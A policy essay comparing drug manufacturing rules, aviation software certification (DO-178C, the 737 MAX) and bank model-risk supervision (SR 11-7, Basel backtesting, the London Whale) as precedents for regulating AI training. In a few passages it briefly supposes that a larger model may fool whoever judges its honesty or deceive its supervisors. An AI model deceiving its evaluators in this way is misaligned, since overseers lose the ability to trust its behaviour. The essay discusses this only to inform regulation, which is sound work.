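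To apply a "current practice" standard, a regulator has to know what the better companies are doing, which is difficult when they treat their methods as trade secrets. FDA argued in 1978 that it alone had seen the facilities and records of every drug manufacturer in the country. A regulator of AI training would need similar access to developers' unpublished methods. Some of those methods would also have to be good. In 1962, Congress could point to manufacturers that already made drugs reliably and ask the rest to catch up. In a field where no company has reliable methods, "current practice" might just mean what most companies do.

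### Heparin and Ranbaxy

Heparin, a blood thinner, comes from pig intestines, and much of the world's supply starts in China. In late 2007 and early 2008, US patients who received it had allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure, and doctors reported dozens of deaths. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that also slows clotting. The standard tests measured the drug's effect on clotting and could not distinguish the two substances, so the contaminated heparin passed. In March 2008, chemists identified the contaminant using methods that could distinguish it from heparin, and the official compendium of drug standards then adopted those methods.

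The manufacturing rules failed as well. FDA had approved the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient without inspecting the plant. Regulating the process might have revealed where the raw material came from, but only if someone had checked. The tests measured a proxy for what mattered, as the diesel tests did, and someone found a cheap way to pass them.

Companies can forge process evidence, as Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, did. To prove that a drug keeps its strength until its expiry date, a manufacturer stores samples and tests them at set intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy gave FDA false dates for such tests. It did some of them weeks or months later than it claimed, and others on the same day or within days of each other instead of months apart. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, reported the company to the authorities. In May 2013 its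 US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, including making false statements to FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million.

A false record can look exactly like a true one, and Ranbaxy's false reports described a sensible testing programme. To detect false reports, inspectors have to compare them with something harder to invent, such as raw instrument data or stored samples. Logs of a training run are computer files, and a developer could edit them at least as easily as a drug company could falsify its test reports.

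### Costs, shortages and slow change

Smaller manufacturers told FDA in the 1970s that its new rules would cost more than they were worth and would not improve drugs. FDA concluded from its own cost analysis that the effect on the economy would not be major. Neither claim could be tested directly, because no one could observe the same industry without the rules. CDC's 1997 note reports that no large nationwide outbreak from contaminated intravenous fluid had occurred since the reforms, but those reforms also included stricter product tests and better monitoring of infections in hospitals, so the result can't be attributed to manufacturing controls alone. Contamination also still occurred. According to *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products*, an outbreak of fungal meningitis in 2012 and 2013 affected 751 patients and killed 64. It was traced to the New England Compounding Center,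 a pharmacy that mixed its own injections and had largely not been held to the rules for manufacturers.

Strict enforcement can also leave patients without a drug. In March 1971 the government was not sure that other companies could supply enough fluid to replace Abbott's, so it first told hospitals how to handle Abbott's bottles more safely, then recalled them nine days later. An FDA-led task force studied 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017, and reported in 2019 that 62% of them ran short after manufacturing or quality problems. This doesn't show that the rules caused the shortages, since a contaminated production line is a problem whether or not regulators inspect it. The task force partly blamed buyers, who did not pay more for better quality systems because they could not see which manufacturers had them.

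The companies in the 1970s also predicted that binding rules would freeze the industry's methods in place. A company with an approved process does have little reason to reopen it, and the history of parametric release gives the prediction some support. Under parametric release, a company sells heat-sterilised drugs on the strength of its process data and skips the sterility test on samples. FDA requires the company to show that it understands the sterilising process and controls it consistently. This approach has a statistical advantage, since testing 20 bottles reveals so little. Yet American Pharmaceutical Review's *Parametric Release* reports that a second company did not apply until 1996, and that only 12 had won approval after almost three decades. In 2004, FDA also published guidance to encourage manufacturers to adopt instruments that measure a product during production and adjust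 the process at once. FDA acknowledged in the guidance that manufacturers had been hesitant and often gave regulatory uncertainty as the reason.

### Trials and factories

Drug law tests outcomes as well as regulating manufacturing, because a company could make a useless drug to a very high standard. It doesn't tell the company how to discover a drug, but it requires well-controlled clinical trials showing that the drug works in patients with the disease. A trial can use only a limited number of batches, though, and patients will take the drug from other batches for decades. Good manufacturing practice keeps those later batches the same as the ones in the trial, so that the trial's results still apply to them.

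Both halves depend on a measured link between process settings and product quality. A manufacturer can establish this link because it repeats the same process and tests the product. AI training differs in several ways.

A developer can copy a trained model's weights exactly, so it needs no controls to keep the copies identical. Sampling is still a problem when testing how the model behaves in use, because people will send it millions of different requests and a test can include only a few of them. The closest equivalent of a drug batch is a training run. A frontier developer completes few full runs and usually changes the data, model size and rewards between runs, so a drug inspector would regard each one as a new process with a single batch.

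AI developers test training methods on smaller models first, as drug companies test manufacturing methods in the laboratory. FDA accepts laboratory results as added assurance but expects the decision to sell a drug to be based on results from full-scale batches, because changing the scale can change the product. The same caution applies to a training method that makes a small model honest, because a larger model may be better at fooling whoever judges its answers.

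Alignment training is easier to repeat than pretraining. A developer could run the same alignment training 20 times on one base model, with different random starting points, and measure how much the results vary. It could also plant a known fault in a model and count how often the training removes it, much as drug companies add virus to a purification step. These experiments would begin to supply the missing link. But even if all 20 runs went well, the developer could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of one in eight. The developer would also need a reliable measure of the model's behaviour, which is much harder to obtain than a count of live spores.

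When a company uses a process only rarely, as with drugs for very few patients, FDA may let it sell a batch before validation is complete, provided that the batch passes all its own tests and the company watches closely for complaints. FDA expects to make this exception rarely. A regulator that applied the same scheme to frontier models would probably have to use the exception nearly every time.

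## Why is aircraft software approved by how it was developed?

Aviation authorities judge the software in an airliner largely by evidence of how a company developed it. The company also tests the software at length, but the worst failures must be so rare that no feasible amount of testing could show the software meets that standard. A drug manufacturer faces a similar limit on testing, but it can use the heat in its steriliser to calculate how many spores survive. Nobody has an equivalent formula for software. Aviation is a useful precedent for AI because its regulators rely on evidence about the development process even though nobody has measured how that process affects the result.

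### Where one in a billion comes from

US aircraft regulations sort failures by their effects. A catastrophic failure, which would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes this to mean that no such failure should be expected in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. As a guide, the FAA accepts a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

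*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains why the limit for each catastrophic failure is about one in a billion hours. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures, and none of them should occur in those 10 million hours. Each must then occur less than about once in a billion hours. The accident record gives the same limit. An earlier generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 possible failures gives one in a billion hours for each.

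The target is not excessive. A failure as rare as the target requires would still have about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

### What a perfect test record can show

If a program fails each independent trial with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect record over *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as it was for a sample of drug bottles. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

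(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The sample sizes given earlier for the deception test and the drug containers follow from this rule.

If each flight hour counts as a trial, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years. A single failure would end the failure-free run, and after the repair the tester would have to show that the repair had not introduced a new fault.

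Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion for a slightly different target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could avoid the wait by measuring how fast a program improves as they remove bugs, and extrapolating. They applied this method to six experimental programs and found that reaching the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

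Some bugs are that rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also give a rule of thumb for judging a program by its test record alone. If it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. Believing much more than that requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the company built the program.

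Computers have become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. They thought the main doubts would then be whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the test results is reliable.

### What DO-178C requires

Regulators get most of that other evidence through DO-178C, a guideline for developing aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the first version in 1982 and completed the current one in 2011. The FAA accepts compliance with it as one way, but not the only way, to get software approved.

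Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft and work out what would happen if each piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The counts below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

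| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer starts from what the aircraft system needs and writes high-level requirements for the software. It refines these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to work from, and then into code. It must record the links in both directions, so that an inspector can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code to the requirement it serves. The inspector can then find functions the developer forgot to implement,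 as well as code that serves no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

At the higher levels, someone outside the development team must check some of the work. The FAA also delegates much of its oversight to engineers it approves who work for the manufacturers. They review a project at several stages, starting well before the software is finished. These engineers have a conflict of interest, but Rushby reports the argument that they know the system better than an outsider could, and that delegating to them lets the FAA use more reviewers.

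### Coverage, worked through

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. In a hypothetical example, the software extends the spoilers, panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are spinning. The programmer writes this decision as "A and (B or C)".

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line of code, and here one test in which the spoilers extend would do that. Decision coverage also requires a test in which they stay down. Tests 1 and 2 in the table below are enough for decision coverage, but both would still pass if a programmer forgot about the spinning wheels and wrote only "A".

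Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this:

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: left wheels spinning | C: right wheels spinning | Spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
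| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. Trying every combination would take only eight tests, but the gap grows quickly as conditions are added. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that a decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for this kind of coverage, against 2ⁿ for every combination. They cite a study of five aircraft computers that found two decisions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 conditions, 37 tests might be enough for Level A, while trying every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

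Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". The faulty line still passes all four tests, and they give it full Level A coverage. But the spoilers would extend in the air if the right wheels were spinning. A fifth test, with only C true, would reveal the error.

To reduce this danger, DO-178C requires engineers to write tests from the software's requirements and only then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A tester who starts from the code tends to treat whatever it does as correct. If the tests miss some code, the developer must find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there.

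### How much DO-178C leaves open

DO-178C does not require a company to use a particular programming language or organise its engineers in a particular way. Holloway writes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that the committee behind the guideline "wanted to avoid prescribing any specific development methodology". DO-178C describes activities that would meet each objective, but a company may use others if the regulator agrees.

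DO-178C is therefore only partly a design standard, although people often describe it as a process standard. The developer must write plans, follow them and keep records, as under a management-based rule. Many objectives also set a result that an intermediate product must meet. For example, requirements must be accurate and consistent, and tests must reach a certain coverage. Like the earlier rule about catching planted errors, these objectives are performance standards for steps in the process rather than for the finished aircraft.

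In practice, companies have less freedom than this suggests. Someone who proposes an alternative method must show that it serves the intent of the objective, which the guideline mostly doesn't state. Rushby gives Level A coverage as an example. It seems to exist to make testing thorough, but it also forces companies to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run, because the tests come from the requirements while coverage is measured on the code. An alternative that only made testing thorough would lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

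Coverage is also expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes an industry survey in which many developers called the Level A requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. New techniques also took a long time to gain acceptance. Some companies used formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, and hoped to do less testing in return. They had trouble getting credit for the proofs, partly because the 1992 version of the guideline called for tests. RTCA addressed this in a supplement to the 2011 version, after a revision that took more than six years. A rule on AI training that took this long to develop would be out of date before it took effect.

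### Does it work?

The safety record is very good. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal accident on a commercial aircraft to a software error. Software has also prevented many deaths. Rushby says that half of all aviation fatalities used to happen because pilots lost track of their position and flew working aircraft into the ground. Software-based warning systems have nearly eliminated these accidents.

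It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the guideline. Rushby points out that regulators state their targets as failure rates, whereas the guideline's objectives all concern correctness, meaning whether the software matches its requirements. Level A has more objectives than Level C, but it is unclear why meeting more of them should make failures rarer.

Rushby's answer builds on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Evidence of careful development can't reveal a failure rate, but it can make perfection more likely. Since perfect software doesn't fail,

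P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use testing to limit the chance that it fails. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so they have to rely entirely on evidence about the development process to show that the software is unlikely to be imperfect. Level A software would meet the target this way only if its chance of being imperfect were about one in a billion.

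Rushby doubts that any process achieves this. Software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries, which suggested a failure rate of about one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft heavily, although they claim no credit for this under the guideline. If that testing keeps the second factor below one in 1,000, the record is consistent with a one in 10,000 chance that Level A software is imperfect. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the process may be 100,000 times weaker than the official reasoning requires, with testing making up part of the difference.

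A record of past successes can't supply the missing evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. Someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. Reducing the chance of failure to one in 10,000 would take about 10,000 successful projects, all similar to the new one. By the same formula, a frontier developer whose five previous models all behaved well could claim only a 6/7 chance that the next one will.

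Several other things may explain the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings go into later rules. New airliners resemble old ones, and big changes come 10 or 20 years apart. A few companies with long experience do most of the work, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. Rushby worried in 2011 that outsourcing was weakening some of these safeguards, and concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the guideline worked, or why. AI development currently has few of these advantages, so a law that copied the guideline's objectives might not produce the same results.

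### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C gives objectives but few reasons for them. Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), working under an agreement with the FAA, tried to write down the missing argument. For each level, their *Explicate ’78* sets out the claim that the software does its job with acceptable safety and traces how the objectives support that claim.

Holloway and Graydon found that the argument depends on work done outside DO-178C, which contains no safety analysis. The standard assumes that a separate process has already produced requirements that include everything needed for safety, and has assigned the software to the right level. If that is true, software that meets its requirements is safe enough. Holloway and Graydon think this reasoning is sound for aircraft, but they warn that DO-178C alone would not serve a field where software developers normally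 write their own requirements. AI companies mostly write their own.

The reconstruction also exposed gaps. The argument depends on the requirements documents being complete, but no objective directly requires anyone to show that they are. Holloway and Graydon could not find a stated reason for many of the objectives. The committee had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but its members disagreed about why, and even more about why an objective applied at one level and not another. This makes the guideline hard to revise safely, because nobody can be sure what purpose a deleted objective served.

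### The critics and their opponents

Critics object mainly that nobody has measured whether meeting the objectives makes software fail less often. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the official position as requiring a very low failure rate and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method". They admit that some people called this a caricature. After a 2014 workshop on the problem, Graydon and Holloway noted in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that no objective directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether it is correct. They also found the good record unconvincing as proof, since careful companies might follow the guideline but build safe software for some other reason.

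Better evidence would be hard to get because accidents are too rare to compare, companies keep their defect records private, and assessors differ in how strictly they apply the objectives. One proposal at the workshop was to check whether software built to a higher level has fewer dangerous faults. Regulators could start collecting the data for such a comparison when they introduce a rule, which would be much easier than reconstructing it decades later.

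Some defenders use the critics' own arithmetic to argue that regulators were right not to demand a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours, since nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators should then admit how little confidence they have before the software enters service. Regulators could set a less demanding target at first and treat the remaining risk as a political decision. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers can measure reliability in at least some cases, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

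The incident reports offer the defenders better support. According to Rushby, they trace essentially all failures of flight software to wrong requirements and none to programming errors. We would expect this if the objectives were catching coding mistakes, as they are mainly meant to. This evidence is indirect, because the reports don't include bugs that never caused an incident, but it suggests that the process does this part of its job well.

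The guideline might also work through its effect on people. Workshop participants suggested that a demanding standard could keep incompetent companies out of the business, or give officials leverage to insist on a safer design. Several thought that the best teams would build safe software without any standard. If they are right, the exact list of objectives matters less than having a strict inspector who might really refuse approval.

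### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

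The software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Boeing had specified a function that could act repeatedly on one faulty sensor, and had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Traceability and coverage offer little protection against mistakes in the requirements. If the software is required to lower the nose when the sensor reads too high, code that does so can be traced to that requirement and will pass its test. Holloway and Graydon had warned in January 2018, nine months before the first crash, that developers could follow the guidance and correctly implement bad requirements.

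The crashes also complicate the claim that software errors had never caused a fatal accident, though it may still be true if an error means a departure from the requirements. Rushby's definition of perfection avoids this loophole because perfect software must meet the requirements it should have had.

Boeing's repair changed the requirements so that MCAS now compares two sensors and does not keep repeating its command. Rushby had earlier proposed a more general safeguard, a small monitoring program that checks the aircraft's basic safety requirements during flight. If a system violates them, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore that system's output. The monitor is easier to get right than the complex system it checks, although someone still has to choose the right requirements.

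### Software with no lines to trace

MCAS had the wrong requirements, but investigators could read them and find the code that implemented them. They could not trace requirements this way in a trained neural network. Suppose an aircraft uses one to spot debris on a runway. Engineers can write down what it should detect and read its code, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it could also run a network trained for a completely different task. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which the training algorithm set, and nobody can say which weights implement which requirement.

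*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that a trained network can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. It can meet the coverage objectives, but doing so reveals almost nothing about how the network will behave on the next image, because the code contains hardly any decisions and a single random input can exercise all of it.

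They argue that a network could still qualify at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. The objectives at that level don't cover low-level requirements or the structure of the code. The developer would need written high-level requirements, tests based on them, and a network that stops learning before it enters service. For the more critical levels, aviation bodies are working on separate rules for machine learning.

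Dmitriev and colleagues expect that a network at any level could meet the objectives for planning, version control and quality assurance, since these hardly depend on the technology. A frontier developer could probably meet them too, but it could not show an inspector which of a model's billions of weights implement the requirement that the model not deceive its supervisors.

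## What did bank supervisors learn from regulating models?

A bank that estimates how much it could lose on its trades tomorrow can check the estimate a day later, whereas nobody can wait long enough to see whether aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours. Bank supervisors have therefore been able to use a performance standard. Since the 1990s, international rules have tested banks' daily estimates against their results and required banks that score poorly to hold more capital. From 2011 to 2026, US supervisors also had broad guidance on how banks should build and check models of every kind. Both the rules and the guidance were in place in 2012, when JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades whose risk its new model had understated.

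### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Banks use models to estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default, the price of a bond that rarely trades, or the bank's losses in a recession. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that used theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates, even if the inputs were partly expert judgement.

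The two agencies were worried about "model risk", the harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Misuse is easy to overlook. For example, a model built on the records of borrowers with steady salaries may be accurate for them but useless for people with irregular incomes.

Under SR 11-7, a developer should state the model's purpose, justify its design, check the data, test the model and document it well enough for a stranger to understand how it works. Other staff should then validate it, generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict. They should examine three things:

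- **Conceptual soundness.** Are the design and assumptions sensible, and do research and evidence support them?
- **Continuing performance.** Is the bank still using the model as intended, or have its products, customers or markets changed? Comparing the model with an alternative can help here.
- **Outcomes.** How do the model's predictions compare with what happened, over a period that the developer did not use to build it?

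The bank should review each model at least once a year. If errors exceed thresholds the bank set in advance, it should adjust or rebuild the model.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve said effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk has the wrong incentives, and a skilled junior analyst whom traders can ignore lacks influence. A drug factory's quality unit has its own authority for the same reason.

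In the four-cell table's terms, this is management-based regulation. Banks chose their own modelling methods and their own thresholds for error.

### How examiners gave it force

SR 11-7 was guidance rather than a binding rule. It had to suit both small lenders and global banks, and the agencies told supervisors to take account of each bank's size and complexity. The agencies already had legal power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, so the guidance could explain what they regarded as sound without creating a new offence. Some models did face binding rules, such as the explicit validation requirements in the capital regulations for the largest banks.

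Banks nonetheless had good reasons to treat the guidance as compulsory. It referred to "supervisory expectations", and the OCC based *Model Risk Management*, its handbook for examiners, on it. Examiners can tell a bank in writing to correct a weakness, and can lower its confidential rating if it doesn't. A bank that may soon want permission for a merger is unlikely to argue with its examiner about whether the guidance is legally binding.

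This made the requirements uncertain. In 2021 the agencies wrote into their regulations that guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners should not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But in 2025 the OCC still had to tell small banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions this clarification.

### The Basel test

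Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's one-day, 99% value-at-risk is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only about one trading day in 100. Supervisors call a day with a larger loss an exception.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, agrees on standards that national authorities then put into law. Its rules allow a bank to use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Banks have a reason to underestimate their risk, because a lower estimate reduces the capital they need. The committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) addressed this by having supervisors count exceptions,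 the days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its model's estimate, over the past 250 trading days (about a year). Supervisors raise the bank's capital requirement as the count rises.

An accurate 99% model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average, but luck will move the count up or down. If days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

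where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. An accurate model therefore has an 8% chance of no exceptions and a 7% chance of exactly five. Since a single pass mark would either fail too many good models or pass too many bad ones, the Committee created three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber (originally yellow) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The chances below come from the error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

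| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone about one year in nine, while a model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of staying in it. A small shortfall in coverage can mean a larger shortfall in the risk estimate. If daily results follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, 99% coverage requires an estimate of 2.33 standard deviations and 97% coverage only 1.88, so a bank whose model covers 97% of days would understate its risk by about a fifth.

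The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, multiplies a bank's risk measure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and by 2.00 in the red zone. The maximum increase is one-third, as it was in 1996, when the multipliers ran from 3 to 4. In the original yellow zone, a bank had to show that its model was fundamentally sound to avoid the increase.

### Does honesty pay?

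A simplified calculation shows how well the multipliers discourage banks from understating risk. Suppose the capital charge is the multiplier times the bank's own value-at-risk, and results are normally distributed. An accurate model has an average multiplier of about 1.53, including increases caused by bad luck, so its average charge is 1.53 × 2.33, or about 3.55 standard deviations. A model with 97% coverage averages 1.82 × 1.88, or about 3.42. The bank saves only 4% by understating its risk, and supervisors will probably question its model.

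A bank can save more by understating its risk further. If it reports half its true risk, it will have about 30 exceptions a year and land in the red zone almost every time, but its charge will be 2.00 × 1.165, or 2.33. That is 34% less than the honest bank's charge, because the penalty stops rising at ten exceptions while the saving keeps growing. Only the supervisor's power to forbid the bank from using the model can deter this. The Basel rules include that power, and a legislature that copies the sliding scale for AI would need something similar.

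Other rules of the test make it harder to cheat. If the bank can't produce the day's estimate or result, that day counts as an exception, so the bank can't avoid exceptions by losing data. The bank must also compare its estimate with both its actual profit or loss and what it would have gained or lost if it had left the previous evening's positions untouched, which removes the effect of trades made during the day. The Basel Committee uses whichever comparison gives more exceptions. Fees don't count towards either result, because steady fee income could hide losses that the model failed to predict.

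The test has two important weaknesses. It counts how often losses exceed the estimate but not by how much, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count once, even though the Basel Committee told supervisors in 1996 that larger excesses were more worrying. The calculation also assumes that each day's result is independent of the others. When markets change abruptly, many exceptions can follow from a single cause, and a model that was accurate in January can enter the red zone by March. The Committee accepted these limits because it preferred an imperfect measure to pure judgement.

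### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. By early 2012 its London traders held such large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts, that others in the market nicknamed one trader the London Whale. In January the office's value-at-risk, an estimate of its potential losses, pushed the bank over its limit. At the end of the month the bank began using a new model that the office had already been developing, and reported risk fell by about half.

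The bank had a separate model review group, as SR 11-7 recommended, and the group approved the new model. According to the bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, the reviewers required only limited comparison with past results, did not scrutinise those results enough and worked under some pressure to finish. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the investigators' finding that the model ran on Excel spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by hand. The reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it never did.

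One formula measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, according to the bank's report, quoted in R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?*. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every movement it measured. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would come out as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The investigators thought this had probably halved the estimate of volatility, meaning how widely rates moved, and lowered value-at-risk.

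Another flaw also lowered the reported risk. Some of the contracts rarely traded, so their recorded prices stayed the same for several days, which made them look less volatile than they were. It is unclear how much of the fall in reported risk came from each flaw.

In April 2012 JPMorgan reported that the office's average value-at-risk in the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it announced large losses, went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The investigators found the formula error only after the bank had dropped the new model.

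The bank could have caught the problem by following its supervisors' advice more closely. SR 11-7 suggested comparing a model with an alternative, and the bank had an obvious one in its old model, whose estimates were twice as high. Nobody adequately explained the difference. The new model also conveniently brought the office's risk back under the limit, which was a reason for reviewers to look harder.

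The Basel test was poorly suited to catching this error. The 1996 version tested the bank as a whole, so results elsewhere in the bank could hide one office's mistakes. The current version also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level must use the regulator's standard formula instead of its own model. But if a desk's estimates are half what they should be, and its daily results are independent and normally distributed, the thirteenth exception would take about 107 trading days on average to arrive. Counting from the end of January 2012, it would have come around the start of July, well after the bank had announced its losses.

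### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but leaves more decisions to each bank.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
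|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervise, according to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Reviewers | Generally staff who did not build the model and do not use it | Rigour matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation |
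| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| List of all models | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Departing from the guidance | Contrary to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The $30 billion figure is a guide rather than a strict boundary, so a smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. Any bank may also decide that a particular model is immaterial, and then do little more than record it and watch for changes that would make it material.

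The agencies attributed the revision to their experience as supervisors, feedback from the industry, and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to match their effort to the risk, since similar models can be dangerous at one bank and harmless at another. A bank that spends a month each year reviewing a trivial model has less time for the model that sets its trading limits.

The London Whale case offers some support for the new view of independence, because JPMorgan's separate review group still approved a bad model. But the old requirements were easier to check, since an examiner can see from a file whether a review took place this year and who did it. A bank that wants to cut costs will find it easier to defend a weak review under the new wording.

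How much the loss of supervisory criticism matters depends on how examiners use their remaining powers. The Federal Reserve says in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Banks no longer have to fear that an examiner will treat every suggestion as an order, but examiners must now connect a weakness to an unsafe practice before they can require the bank to fix it. That connection is easy to show after a $6 billion loss and much harder beforehand, when the only evidence may be a thin validation report.

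### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default but not to a chatbot that summarises the borrower's loan application for an employee.

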